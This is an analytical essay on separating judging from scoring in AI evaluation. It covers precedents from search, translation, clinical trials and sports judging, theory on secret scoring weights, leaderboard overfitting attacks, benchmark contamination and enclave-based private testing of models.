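Researchers who evaluate search engines separated judging from scoring long before language models existed. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run since 1992, gives every participating team the same queries, and each team submits a ranked list of documents for each one. The organisers merge the top of all the lists into one pool and remove duplicates. An assessor then reads the pooled documents and marks each one relevant or not, without knowing which system found it. A program compares each system's list with these judgments and calculates measures such as precision, the share of retrieved documents that are relevant.

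Pooling hides a system's identity better than removing names does. Several systems often find the same document, and none of them wrote it, so it carries no trace of their style. An assessor who wanted to help one team would not know which documents to favour. AI models write their own answers, so evaluators can't pool those answers in the same way. Evaluators could split the answers into factual claims, merge the duplicates, and have a judge check each claim once, though that would leave qualities such as clarity unjudged.

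Pooling can also underrate later systems, because the scoring program normally treats documents outside the pool as irrelevant. A later system that finds relevant documents nobody had found before gets no credit for them.

Machine translation is closer to AI evaluation, because the judge reads text that a system wrote. Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a scheme in which translators mark errors instead of giving scores. Freitag, Foster and colleagues used it in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) to reassess translations from WMT, an annual competition for translation systems. Professional translators followed written guidelines that did not mention points. They highlighted each error, gave it a category such as mistranslation or grammar, and labelled it major, minor or neutral. They read translations from ten unnamed sources, some of them human, in random order.

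The researchers applied the weights afterwards: 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one, 0.1 for minor punctuation, and 25 for a passage too garbled to analyse. A sentence with one major mistranslation, one clumsy phrase and one misplaced comma would score 5 + 1 + 0.1 = 6.1, where 0 is perfect. *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023) later applied the same weights to errors that a language model had marked, so the scheme also works with an AI judge.

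These weights were only weakly hidden. The translators had used MQM before, so they may have known that its standard recommends counting a major error as ten minor ones. Even without that knowledge, they could help a favourite by labelling its major errors minor, because judges who grade severity also set most of an error's weight.

The study also does not show how much difference separation made by itself. The MQM ranking differed greatly from WMT's original one, but WMT had mostly used crowd workers and researchers as judges. When other professional translators gave overall scores from 0 to 6, their ranking of the systems was nearly the same as the MQM ranking.

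WMT has since moved partly away from separated scoring. Its annotators now use Error Span Annotation, in which they mark errors as major or minor and then score the passage from 0 to 100. A score can be calculated from the marks, but *Error Span Annotation* (2024) uses the annotator's own score as the main one. The method drops MQM's detailed error categories, which makes annotation less laborious. According to *In the Blind* (2026), annotators in the 2026 competition marked 561,481 errors across 48 systems without assigning error categories.

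In the current method, annotators use their marks as a guide but choose the overall score themselves. Organisers can still compare the two to look for annotators who consistently score one system higher than their marks justify. A newer method called RATE, which *Beyond Prompts* (2026) uses alongside the other two, again calculates the overall score from the severity of the errors.

### Committees that check trial results

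Clinical trials often have a second judge assess patients' outcomes. *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* describes the usual procedure. Doctors at each hospital first decide whether a patient has had an event such as a second stroke. They send brain scans, video footage or other evidence to a central committee of experts, who decide for themselves, ideally without knowing which treatment the patient received. The committee's decision normally replaces the local doctor's in the analysis.

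In AI evaluation terms, the committee is a second judge rather than a scorer, since statisticians calculate the trial's result with or without it. Studies of these committees therefore show what an independent, blinded judge adds, but provide little evidence about the effect of having someone else compute the score.

The committee often makes little difference to a trial's results. The POINT trial gave 4,881 patients with minor strokes or temporary stroke symptoms aspirin plus either clopidogrel or a placebo. *Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process* found that the committee's decisions did not substantially change the estimated effects, and suggests that committees may make no meaningful difference when trials hide the treatments well and train the local doctors. *Central adjudication of serious adverse events did not affect trial's safety results* reached a similar conclusion about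 side effects in another stroke trial.

*Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials* found that committees and local doctors gave similar estimates for cardiovascular death, and for death and hospitalisation combined. They agreed less well on hospitalisation for heart failure alone. In one trial, PARAGON-HF, the result was borderline with the committee's decisions but nominally positive with the local doctors'. It was also positive when experts re-examined the cases with less strict criteria.

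The committee may have been wrong. Committees usually review only the events that local doctors report, so they can reject false events but can't add any that the doctors missed. They may also reject a real event because the paperwork is incomplete. An AI evaluator who sends only the "criterion met" verdicts to a second judge would create the same imbalance, since the review could lower scores but never raise them. Sending a random sample of all verdicts avoids this.

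A blinded committee can still classify outcomes wrongly. Kahan, Feagan and Jairath (2017), in *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials*, point out that misclassified outcomes can distort a trial's estimate and make a real effect harder to detect, and that researchers have little consensus on how best to adjudicate them.

### The scorer can game the result too

Separated scoring shifts power from the judge to whoever writes the scoring rule. Suppose honest judges apply the same ten criteria as before. Model X meets the two criteria worth 20 points each, and Model Y meets the two worth 10 points each and three of those worth 5. With these weights, X wins by 40 to 35, but if every criterion counts for 10 points, Y wins by 50 to 20. As in the crypto accounting test, the choice of rule decides which model comes first. If the scorer chooses the rule after seeing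 the verdicts, checking the judges' work won't reveal this, because every verdict is correct.

Freitag and colleagues chose their error weights after collecting ratings. They kept a minor error at 1 point, tried values from 1 to 10 for a major error, and used resampling to see how stable the ranking of systems was at each value. They chose 5 because it best balanced a stable ranking with the ability to tell systems apart. There is no sign that they chose it to favour anyone. They worked at Google, and the system from DeepMind, its sister company, came eighth out of ten.

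They also had less freedom than the invented example suggests. Judging by their published averages, no weight from 1 to 10 would have put a machine ahead of the human translators. The choice mattered only in close contests. For Chinese to English, a weight of 5 put VolcTrans narrowly ahead of WeChat as the best machine, while a weight of 1 would have left them almost level. A system that makes fewer errors of every kind comes first under any sensible weighting. Scorers have the most room to cheat when competitors have different strengths, as leading AI models often do.

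*Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) used errors that annotators had marked for a 2023 study, which did not calculate any scores. Those annotators could not have aimed for a particular total, because no scoring rule existed yet. But the researchers who chose the rule could see all the annotations. They compared three sets of weights on repeated random samples and preferred the set with the most stable rankings. Stability is a sensible test but a limited one, because a rule that scored translations by length alone would also rank systems consistently.

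Besides choosing weights, the scorer must make other decisions, such as what to do when an AI judge returns no usable verdict. Hisada and colleagues retried up to ten times, then left the affected response out of the model's score instead of counting the criterion as unmet. The missing verdicts involved very long responses, so counting them as unmet would have penalised models that write long responses.

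The obvious remedy is to fix the whole rule in advance, in a dated document that the scorer can't alter. It would set out the weights, the cut-offs, the averaging method, the treatment of missing verdicts and excluded tasks, and the choice of judge. Before comparing nine AI judges with physicians, Hisada and colleagues wrote down how they would select a judge. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to state which results would show that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and whether they registered in advance what would prove their conclusions wrong.

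A rule fixed in advance can still be unfair. A developer who knows that its model writes good code but poor prose can give code most of the weight before the test begins. The evaluator can reduce this risk by having someone with no stake in the result choose the weights, or by publishing the ranking under several reasonable rules so that readers can see whether the order changes.

The person who sets the weights should also not see the answers. In the Japanese health test, physicians reviewed the criteria, could propose new point values for them, and judged a model's response in the same sitting. This saved reading time, but a physician who had just seen a good answer fail a criterion might have been tempted to soften it. The risk to the final ranking was small because the responses came from models that were not among the 18 the researchers later compared.

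Sometimes the evaluator finds a mistake in the rule after the test, such as the minus sign on good first-aid advice. Keeping the rule would produce a wrong score, but correcting it at that point makes gaming possible again. The evaluator can publish both scores and explain the correction.

### Keeping the names masked until the analysis is final

No document can cover every decision in advance, and blind analysis guards against bias in the rest. The scorer works with coded data and learns which model is which only after the analysis is final. *Stop Fooling Yourself! (Diagnosing and Treating Confirmation Bias)* (Born, 2024) describes the steps for a laboratory experiment in which some mice receive a drug and others a placebo. A colleague outside the experiment assigns the mice at random, tosses a coin to decide which group to call 1 and which to call 2, and keeps the key hidden. The analyst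 sees each animal's group number, which is enough to compare the groups, but the colleague reveals which group received the drug only when the analysis is complete.

An analyst who knows which patients received the drug might, like an unblinded assessor, settle doubtful cases in the drug's favour, for example when deciding whether to exclude a faulty measurement.

An AI evaluator can follow the same steps with model names in place of treatments. However, the codes may not hide which model is which. If everyone expects one model to win, the scorer will assume that it is the one at the top of the table. To prevent this, the colleague could shuffle the codes separately for each task, so that the scorer sees no overall ranking until the decisions about what to exclude are final. Physicists use a similar method, in which a colleague adds a secret number to the measurements and removes it at the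 end.

### Dropping the highest and lowest scores

When several judges score the same work, the scoring rule must also include a way to combine their scores. Many sports use a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest. This reduces the effect of one biased judge and might also discourage judges from exaggerating their scores.

*Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism* (Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2026) includes a halfpipe run that received scores of 93, 93, 90, 94, 90 and 92. After the highest score and one of the two lowest are dropped, the average is 92.00. If the judge who gave 94 had given 99, the trimmed average would still have been 92.00, but a plain average would have risen from 92.00 to 92.83. Trimming does not completely remove a biased judge's influence, however. If that judge's honest score was 92, giving it would have made the trimmed average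 91.75, so the two extra points still gained the skier a quarter of a point.

Krumer and colleagues tested whether trimming changes how judges vote. In freeski halfpipe, skiers perform tricks in a channel of snow, and each judge gives an overall score from 0 to 100. Until the 2018/19 season, competitions used the plain average of five judges' scores. They then switched to six judges, or occasionally seven, and began dropping the highest and lowest scores. Using 29,383 scores from before and after the change, the researchers compared judges who shared a skier's nationality with the other judges of the same run.

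Before the change, judges gave their compatriots 0.365 points more than the rest of the panel did. Afterwards the difference was 0.125 points, which could be due to chance. Before the change, judges also gave compatriots the panel's highest score in about 28% of runs, compared with the 20% expected from five impartial judges. Afterwards, they did so in 19.4% of runs for men and 21.2% for women, compared with an expected 16.7%.

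Krumer and colleagues may be right to conclude that trimming made the judges more sincere, but their evidence does not establish it. The bias fell by 0.240 points with a standard error of 0.168, so the drop could be due to chance. A bias can be statistically significant before a change and not after it without having shrunk. In finals, where the stakes are highest, the bias fell from 0.635 to 0.105 points among men but only from 0.477 to 0.468 among women.

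Two other changes at about the same time could also have reduced national bias. Judging panels grew, but by the researchers' own calculation this could account for a reduction of at most 20%, and the observed fall was 66%. From the 2019/20 season, an automatic alert also warned the head judge when scores were far apart, which could have discouraged favouritism without any trimming. Krumer and colleagues reply that the spread of scores within a run did not shrink after the alert was introduced. Snowboard halfpipe used trimming throughout the period, so if national bias fell there as well, trimming was probably not the cause.

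Laboratory experiments offer some evidence that trimming makes votes more truthful. Krumer and colleagues cite one in which more participants voted sincerely when only the middle vote counted, the most extreme form of trimming. In another, participants always misreported their preferences, but their reports were closer to the truth when more votes were trimmed.

Trimming extreme scores limits the damage from one eccentric AI judge in a panel, just as it does with human judges, though it can't help when most of the judges share a bias. Trimming may also lead human judges to vote more honestly, because the official results mark which scores the organisers dropped and a reputation for extreme scores could harm a career. (Figure skating, however, kept its judges' scores anonymous for some years.) An AI judge has no career to protect and usually has no information about how the scorer will combine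 its verdict with others, so there is little reason to expect trimming to change how it judges.

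## When should a secret scoring rule reduce gaming, in theory?

A developer who knows the scoring weights can build a model to suit them, even if the judge can't see them. The developer has limited money, staff and computing power, and can use them to make a model better at law, code, admitting what it doesn't know, or many other things. An evaluator can score only some of these qualities. If the developer knows which ones, it can work on those, neglect the rest, and get a score that overstates how good the model is.

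The evaluator could keep the choice secret, as schools do with examination questions. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces this idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that people preparing for civil service tests would study the whole field if they could not know which part the examiners would choose. As a modern example of the opposite policy, the paper cites the magazine *U.S. News*, which ranked American law schools by a formula with published weights. Some law schools cut their full-time student numbers to raise their median test score, and created jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures.

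### Ten units of effort

Suppose a developer has ten units of effort to divide between two qualities of a model, A and B. Each quality is worth the square root of the effort spent on it, so the first unit adds more than the tenth. The model's true quality is the sum of these two values, but the evaluator can score only one of them.

| What the developer expects | Effort on A and B | True quality |
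|---|---|---|
| The evaluator will score A | 10 and 0 | √10 ≈ 3.16 |
| The evaluator will score A with 80% probability, otherwise B | 9.4 and 0.6 | 3.84 |
| The evaluator will score A or B with equal probability | 5 and 5 | 2√5 ≈ 4.47 |

In the last row, the developer's average score is half of √a plus half of √b, where a and b are the efforts, and an even split maximizes this score. The developer can know that the evaluator will toss a coin, as long as the result stays secret until the work is finished. In the middle row, the developer can make a good guess but is still far from certain, and about half of the benefit of secrecy is gone.

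The result depends on diminishing returns. If every unit of effort added one point instead, an even split would give a certain score of 5, while putting everything into A would give 10 or 0, which also averages 5. A risk-neutral developer, which cares only about the average, would have no reason to prefer the even split. If A were slightly easier to improve, so that each unit spent on it added 1.1 points, that developer would abandon B, because A alone would average 5.5 and the even split 5.25. A risk-averse developer, which would accept a lower average to avoid the chance of a zero, might still divide its effort.

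Even with diminishing returns, the effect of secrecy also depends on how scores are rewarded. Secrecy should encourage balance more reliably in tests with a modest pass mark than in contests for first place. Under the square-root rule, an even split scores 2.24 whichever quality the evaluator picks, while putting everything into A scores 3.16 or 0. If only a score above 3 reaches the top of a leaderboard, the developer will gamble on one quality, since the even split never wins. If the model needs a score of 2 to pass a safety test, the even split always passes and the gamble fails half the time.

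If the evaluator can score both qualities, it can publish equal weights, and the developer will again spend five units on each. Secrecy would then add nothing in this example. The case for secrecy is therefore strongest when scoring everything costs too much, as it may when human experts are the judges.

### A coin toss between two sets of weights

Publishing equal weights works in the example because returns diminish, but it fails in a model by Ederer and colleagues. In that model, a worker does two tasks for an employer, who sees only an imperfect measure of the effort on each. The worker finds one task λ times as hard as the other, and only the worker knows which. The easier task stays easier however much of it the worker does, so if both pay the same rate, the worker does only that one.

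The employer could pay λ times as much for the harder task, which would make the worker willing to do both. But the employer doesn't know which task each worker finds harder. A worker who finds the better-paid task easy would take the same contract and do only that task. Ederer and colleagues prove that no published rule that pays a fixed rate for each unit of measured performance, or even a menu of such rules, can get both types of worker to do both tasks.

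Their alternative is a coin toss between two rules. One pays a rate β for the first task and a lower rate, kβ, for the second, and the other rule reverses the rates. The worker knows both rules but chooses how to work before learning which one applies. A worker who does only one task risks receiving the lower rate for all of it, and a risk-averse worker insures against this by doing some of each. If the worker does both tasks, the difference between the two efforts is:

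gap = ln[(λ − k) ÷ (1 − kλ)] ÷ [rβ(1 − k)]

Suppose each unit of effort on the harder task burdens the worker 1.2 times as much as a unit on the easier one, k is 0, β is 1, and r, which measures risk aversion, is 4. The worker then puts about 0.23 units of effort into the easier task and 0.19 into the harder one. A published rule with equal rates that drew the same total effort, with effort on the harder task weighted by 1.2, would produce 0.45 units on the easier task and none on the harder one. But if r were below about 0.4, the worker would ignore the harder task despite the coin toss.

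The argument needs three assumptions: the worker knows something the employer doesn't, the worker is sufficiently risk-averse, and the employer values balanced effort across tasks enough to outweigh the worker's preference for one task. If any one of them fails, some published rule does better than a secret one. Even when all three hold, the employer must pay a risk-averse worker extra to accept the uncertain wage that secrecy creates.

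Ederer and colleagues identify conditions under which the benefit exceeds that price, provided that the employer values balance enough:

- the worker only slightly prefers one task to the other;
- the worker is very risk-averse and the measurements contain little random error;
- the random errors in the two measurements are small, or nearly always go in the same direction.

The last condition matters because paying equally for two measurements averages out some of the luck in each. Unequal weights lose this benefit, but errors that always move together wouldn't cancel under equal weights either. In the extreme versions of these cases, the coin toss works almost as well for the employer as knowing which task each worker finds easier.

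Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, apply this model to a leaderboard that combines several measures with weights the developer doesn't know. The first assumption fits this case well, since a developer probably knows better than an outsider whether code or law would be easier to improve. Risk aversion is more doubtful, because a company that wants the publicity of first place may prefer a gamble, though one that fears failing a safety test may not. The evaluator also pays the developer no wage, so the developer bears the uncertainty without compensation and might refuse to take part.

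A secret scoring rule may also fail to reduce gaming when tests give only a pass or a fail. Ederer and colleagues note that their coin toss would not reduce gaming in an earlier model by MacDonald and Marx, where each task either succeeds or fails and effort changes only the chance of success. The worker's chance of a reward is then the average of the chances of success on the two tasks, and balancing them doesn't make the reward any safer. So a pass mark encourages balanced effort only if a developer that spreads its effort can be fairly sure of passing.

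The model also excludes more complicated published rules. Ederer and colleagues concede that some published rule would beat the coin toss if the employer could use any rule, but they consider such rules too hard to describe and understand. A fairly simple rule might work for an AI test. An evaluator could announce that the score will be the lower of the marks for A and B, which would give the developer a reason to improve whichever is worse. That requires marking both, so the argument for secrecy again depends largely on cost. Ederer and colleagues expect secrecy to be considerably more attractive when an employer can afford to measure only one task and can hide which one. With many tasks, they find that rewarding a smaller random selection affects the worker in much the same way as making the weights more unequal.

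They also find that the employer does at least as well by choosing between the two rules after seeing the results. The employer would choose the cheaper one, so a worker who neglected a task should expect that task to count most. This works because the employer only wants to pay less. An evaluator who favours one model could choose whichever rule makes it win, so a random draw is safer.

### When hiding the rule causes more errors

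In these examples, the developer does real work but misdirects it. Strategic classification, a different body of theory, deals with changes that improve nothing. The usual example is a loan applicant who holds several credit cards to look like a safer borrower. A bank that expects this can set its approval threshold high enough that only good borrowers will find it worth the effort to meet.

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens if the bank then keeps the bar secret. In one of its simulations, applicants with a true score of 0 or more are good borrowers, and anyone can raise their apparent score by up to 2 points before the trouble outweighs the value of the loan. The bank therefore sets its bar at 2. If it publishes the bar, every good borrower reaches it and no bad borrower tries, so the bank makes no mistakes.

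Now suppose the bank hides the bar and applicants guess that it is 1.9. Good borrowers with true scores below 1.9 raise their apparent scores to exactly 1.9, and the bank rejects them all. If true scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the bank wrongly rejects about 48% of all applicants because they guessed 0.1 too low. A guess of 2.1 would do much less harm, because only good borrowers with true scores below 0.1, about 4% of applicants, would give up.

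Ghalme and colleagues call the increase in the bank's error rate the "price of opacity". In the simulation, each applicant estimated the bar from other people's results. The increase was about 50 percentage points when applicants had seen only a few results. It levelled off at about 30 points once they had seen around 100, by which time their estimates were almost exactly right. Better estimates probably didn't help more because of the lopsided effect of guessing too low. In a related simulation, secrecy raised the error rate by about 35 points in roughly half the runs and didn't change it in the rest.

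Ghalme and colleagues also simulated gaming on 20,222 real loan requests from Prosper, an online lending platform. When applicants had little information, keeping the rule secret raised the bank's error rate by about 9 percentage points, and the bank wrongly rejected about half of the good borrowers it would have accepted under a published rule. Secrecy still added about 4 points of error when each applicant had seen 4,096 results.

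Secrecy is certain to increase the error rate if it changes more than twice as many results as the published rule gets wrong. Each changed result either corrects a mistake or introduces one, and secrecy cannot correct more mistakes than the published rule made. For example, if the published rule is wrong about 5% of applicants and secrecy changes the results of more than 10%, at most 5% of applicants get a corrected result, so more than 5% get a newly wrong one.

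Secrecy can sometimes reduce errors, and Ghalme and colleagues built one example in which it did. It can also increase them, because the bank sets its bar for applicants who know the scoring rule but then hides the rule from them. A bank that knew how applicants would guess could choose a better bar, although Ghalme and colleagues consider such knowledge unrealistic. An AI evaluator would make the bank's mistake if it raised a pass mark because it expected developers to tune their models to the test, and then hid the test so that they couldn't. Good models might then fail. The risk is smaller if the evaluator never adjusted the pass mark for gaming.

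Hidden rules may also favour developers with better information. In the loan data, applicants with few connections on the platform had less to learn from, and some missed loans they could have had. Truong and colleagues suggest that AI developers could pool their results to work out what a private test contains, which would disadvantage small companies outside the group.

Truong and colleagues conclude that in most models of this kind some secrecy helps curb gaming, though they acknowledge that this depends on the assumptions. The two theories here disagree partly because they describe different behaviour. Secrecy is more promising against a developer that does real work on too few qualities than against one that makes cosmetic changes the evaluator has already allowed for.

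### How published scores reveal the secret

A secret rule becomes less secret each time the evaluator publishes a score. In the example with ten units of effort, one score may be enough to reveal the rule, because a developer whose model is good at A and bad at B can infer from a high score that the evaluator chose A. Ten hidden weights stay secret a little longer, but a developer that can tell which criteria its answers met can work them all out from only ten sufficiently different scores. The evaluator can easily draw new weights before each round, whereas replacing the questions and answers takes much more work.

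*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies this problem in machine learning competitions. Teams submit answers to a fixed set of questions, the organiser keeps the answer key secret, and a public leaderboard shows each team's best score. On a test with 100 yes-or-no questions, a team could answer "yes" to everything, then change one answer at a time and keep each change that raises the score. After about 100 submissions, it would have the whole key without learning anything about the subject.

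Rounding the scores would stop that, but Blum and Hardt describe an attack that survives moderate rounding. A team submits many lists of random answers, keeps those that score at least 50%, and answers each question as the majority of the kept lists do. Each kept list is barely better than chance, but their majority vote is more accurate. With 4,000 questions and exact scores, by a rough calculation, 400 random lists would raise the team's score from 50% to about 57%, and 1,600 would raise it to about 64%. The team would still get only half the answers right on new questions.

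Their remedy, the Ladder, limits what the leaderboard reveals. If a submission beats the team's previous best by a set margin, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a margin of one point and a displayed best of 70%, a submission that scores 70.4% changes nothing, while one that scores 71.6% moves the display to 72%. A team that submits random answers will usually see no change. The display can rise only about 100 times, which limits how much any team can learn from it.

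Blum and Hardt measure the leaderboard's error as the largest gap, at any point in the competition, between the displayed best score and the true quality of the best submission so far. True quality means the score on an unlimited supply of similar questions. With k submissions and n questions, and leaving out constant factors, the bounds are:

| Leaderboard | Bound on the error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary leaderboard under the random-answer attack | At least √(k/n) |
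| Ladder with a well-chosen margin, against any strategy | At most (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) |
| Any leaderboard at all, in the worst case | At least √(log k/n) |

On a test with 10,000 questions, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the first bound by 10 and the second by only about 1.1. The Ladder therefore works well even when teams submit many times, but it needs a large test. For 100 submissions on a test with 1,100 questions, the size of the law and finance test, the full formula guarantees with 95% confidence only that the error stays below about 32 percentage points. That is much too loose to separate leading models, although it is a worst-case bound and the error should be smaller in ordinary use.

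Blum and Hardt tested a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin. In a simulated attack on 4,000 hidden answers, the ordinary leaderboard soon showed badly inflated scores, while the Ladder's were only slightly too high. They then applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a competition hosted on the website Kaggle and got nearly the same ranking as Kaggle had. The teams in that competition had done little to exploit the leaderboard, so the result suggests that the Ladder does little harm to honest teams, but it doesn't show how well the Ladder would stop dishonest ones. The Ladder does, however, prevent honest teams from seeing whether a small change has helped.

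A team can also weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts, so if a team had ten accounts, the organiser would need a test about ten times as large. Blum and Hardt suggest running a separate Ladder for each place on the leaderboard instead of for each team, which does not rely on teams keeping to one account.

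The Ladder limits only what a developer can learn from scores. Truong and colleagues point out that an evaluator who tests a commercial model through the company's own service has to send the company the questions, which it can keep.

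## What has happened when tests and rubrics were kept from developers and models?

Evaluators have hidden questions from developers far more often than they have hidden rubrics or weights, so most of the practical evidence concerns questions. Truong and colleagues recall an early warning from 2023, when GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests, but none of ten recent ones. All twenty were among the site's easiest. If the two sets had been equally hard, a model that solved ten of the twenty would have had about a 1 in 185,000 chance of solving exactly the ten old ones. The recent problems may have been somewhat harder, but the most likely explanation is that GPT-4's training data included the old problems or their solutions.

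Researchers call this contamination, and it can happen without bad intent, because developers train models on much of the internet and a published test can easily end up in the training data. Trask and colleagues cite work by Schaeffer and colleagues (2026), who found that contamination raises scores, and more so in larger models. That is a problem for leaderboards, because the largest models tend to compete for the top places. Trask and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues as strong evidence of leaked test questions in roughly half of 31 models. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) points out that the study's abstract mentions only "substantial instances", so the fraction seems to be Trask and colleagues' own reading.

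### How much does it help to have seen the test?

The usual way to measure contamination is to keep some questions private and compare a model's scores on the public and private sets. Suppose a new model scores 82% on 500 public questions and 71% on 500 private ones written by the same experts. Some of the 11-point gap may be due to the private questions being harder. Evaluators can estimate this difference by testing an older model whose training ended before the public questions were published. If that model scores 64% on the public set and 60% on the private set, the private questions are probably about 4 points harder, which leaves about 7 points for contamination.

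Even with a total of 1,000 questions, those 7 points could be due to chance. Treating the four scores as independent gives a margin of error of about 8 points either way. The true margin is probably smaller, because both models answered the same questions and an unusually hard question lowers both scores. The correction also assumes that the harder questions lower a strong model's score as much as a weak one's. An evaluator therefore needs a large private set or a large effect before concluding that a model was trained on the test.

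A private test without a matching public test can't provide this comparison. In October 2026, Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations, introduced DualChem, a 600-question chemistry test built with a US government centre for AI standards. The questions cover topics with both harmless and dangerous uses. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, models answered about half of the questions accurately, and the best reached about 67%. Scale says it kept the questions private so that no model could have seen them. That may well make the scores more trustworthy, but the scores don't show it, because nobody knows how the same models would have done if the questions had been public for a year.

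Scale also tested about 30 models on DualChem. If it reached any of them through their developers' own services, those developers received the questions, and keeping the test private for the next round would depend on a promise not to store them.

### Hiding the questions but explaining the test

Truong and colleagues propose that evaluators hide a test's questions, its answer key, the rule for matching answers to the key, and the method for combining the results. Evaluators would publish what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does.

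Truong and colleagues model their approach on the SAT, the American college admission test. The College Board keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Outsiders can therefore judge whether the test is sensible without being able to cheat on it. But Truong and colleagues note that an SAT candidate forgets most of the questions, whereas a company may have a record of them.

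They compare four AI tests with this ideal:

- The Face Recognition Vendor Test, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs, tests companies' algorithms on images the companies never see. NIST often keeps the images secret after the test as well, but publishes detailed results and analyses of the errors.
- SEAL, a set of leaderboards from Scale AI, uses unpublished questions by experts and excludes models that may have seen the questions through earlier testing.
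- Chatbot Arena gets new questions from its visitors all the time and publishes its data and ranking method.
- HELM, from Stanford University, publishes nearly everything, including the questions and the models' answers. It withholds some medical items to protect patients.

The comparison is a useful overview, but it doesn't show that the secret tests rank models more accurately. Truong and colleagues rate each test's secrecy and trustworthiness in words such as "medium-high" without measuring either, and their evidence that secrecy works is mostly theoretical.

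The proposal is also unclear about the scoring rule, the part that matters most for hidden weights. Truong and colleagues class the method for combining results as content that should be hidden, but elsewhere they want the scoring criteria and an explanation of how scores are derived to be public. An evaluator could perhaps do both by publishing the list of qualities it scores and hiding the point values and cut-offs. But readers would also need the point values to check whether different weights would have changed the winner.

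Truong and colleagues stress that an evaluator must keep replacing whatever it hides. They recommend rotating the hidden questions, writing new ones and limiting how often anyone can take the test.

NIST began a broader programme of this kind in July 2026. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes it as a "sequestered" test environment, meaning that the test data stay with NIST. In the first three tasks, models analyse images from quantum science, genomics and public safety. According to MeriTalk, experts can contribute a dataset and a task and learn how leading models perform on it, while developers can submit a model and learn how it compares with others on the growing collection of tasks. NIST scheduled the first tests for August 2026, so it is too early to know whether the programme's rankings differ from public ones.

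This arrangement works only if both groups trust NIST, because NIST holds the questions and receives the models. Its government scientists are probably a reasonable choice for that role because they have no product to sell. But they still depend on others to contribute data, and a developer that supplied a dataset and also entered a model would know part of the test in advance, unless NIST's rules for participants prevented it.

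### Twenty-seven attempts at a blind vote

Visitors to Chatbot Arena type a prompt, read answers from two models whose names are hidden, and vote for the better answer. The site uses the votes to rate the models with Elo, a system from chess in which beating a strong opponent raises a rating more than beating a weak one.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) showed how a developer could take advantage of the site without deceiving voters about a model's identity. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4, which MINT Research confirmed from the paper. Truong and colleagues add that Meta reportedly published only the strongest.

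Picking the highest-rated of 27 variants raises the rating even if all the variants are equally good. Each rating depends partly on luck, such as which prompts and voters a variant got. If luck shifts ratings by a standard deviation of 10 points, the luckiest of 27 equally good variants will, on average, appear about 20 points better than it is.

In practice the variants would also differ in quality, and choosing the best of several real candidates is good engineering. If true quality also varied by 10 points, the winner would appear about 28 points above the average variant, and about half of that lead would be real. A fresh set of votes would remove the other half. So an evaluator that allows private testing could discard the trial votes and rate each published model only on new ones.

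Fresh votes wouldn't solve the problem if the developer had used the trials to learn what voters like, because a variant that flatters its readers or writes at a length they enjoy will keep winning with new voters. The rating is a fair measure of which answers visitors prefer but a poor measure of correctness, so whether this counts as gaming depends on what the rating is for.

The published Elo formula seems to be the least of the problems, though Truong and colleagues partly blame it because they say it gives developers a target. A developer with 27 variants can keep the one that wins most often without using the formula. Limiting the number of private variants, or publishing all their results, would address this selection directly.

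*The Leaderboard Illusion* also found that leading companies' proprietary models appeared in more contests, and stayed on the site longer, than open-weight models. Every contest gives a company another real prompt. Although the questions were new each day, some developers saw many more of them than others did, which gave them a better idea of what the next visitor would ask.

### Putting the model and the questions in a locked box

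An evaluator who wants to test a commercial model privately has had two poor choices, sending the company the questions or asking it for the model's parameters. Trask and colleagues know of no case in which a developer handed over a leading model's unencrypted parameters just to protect a test. In August 2026 they described a third option, which two evaluators had tried on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small and cheap model from 2025.

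The first evaluator was AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit auditor. It used reserved prompts that no model had ever processed from AILuminate, a safety test by the consortium MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate evaluation with its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore in particular. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, supplied the program that coordinated the two sides.

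Both sides put their secrets into a secure enclave, a computer that even its owner can't look inside. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. The chip encrypts everything in memory with keys that never leave it, and signs a digital fingerprint of the software it is running. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates. In the pilot, the enclave was a machine in Google's cloud with an Intel processor and one Nvidia H100 chip.

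Trask and colleagues describe the procedure roughly as follows:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a test, and one of them starts and pays for the enclave. That party can switch it off, but has no other special power over it.
2. The enclave produces its signed fingerprint. Each party checks that it matches the software they agreed on before sending anything secret.
3. If their programs need to fit together closely, each side can first share a dummy version of its model or test for the other to practise on.
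4. The developer sends in the model's parameters and the code that runs it. The evaluator sends in the prompts and any code of its own. Encryption protects all of this on the way.
5. Each party reads the other's code, with the trade secrets blacked out. A program verifies that the blacked-out parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
6. Once both parties approve, the enclave runs the model on the prompts and releases the results to whichever party they chose beforehand. Then it shuts down.

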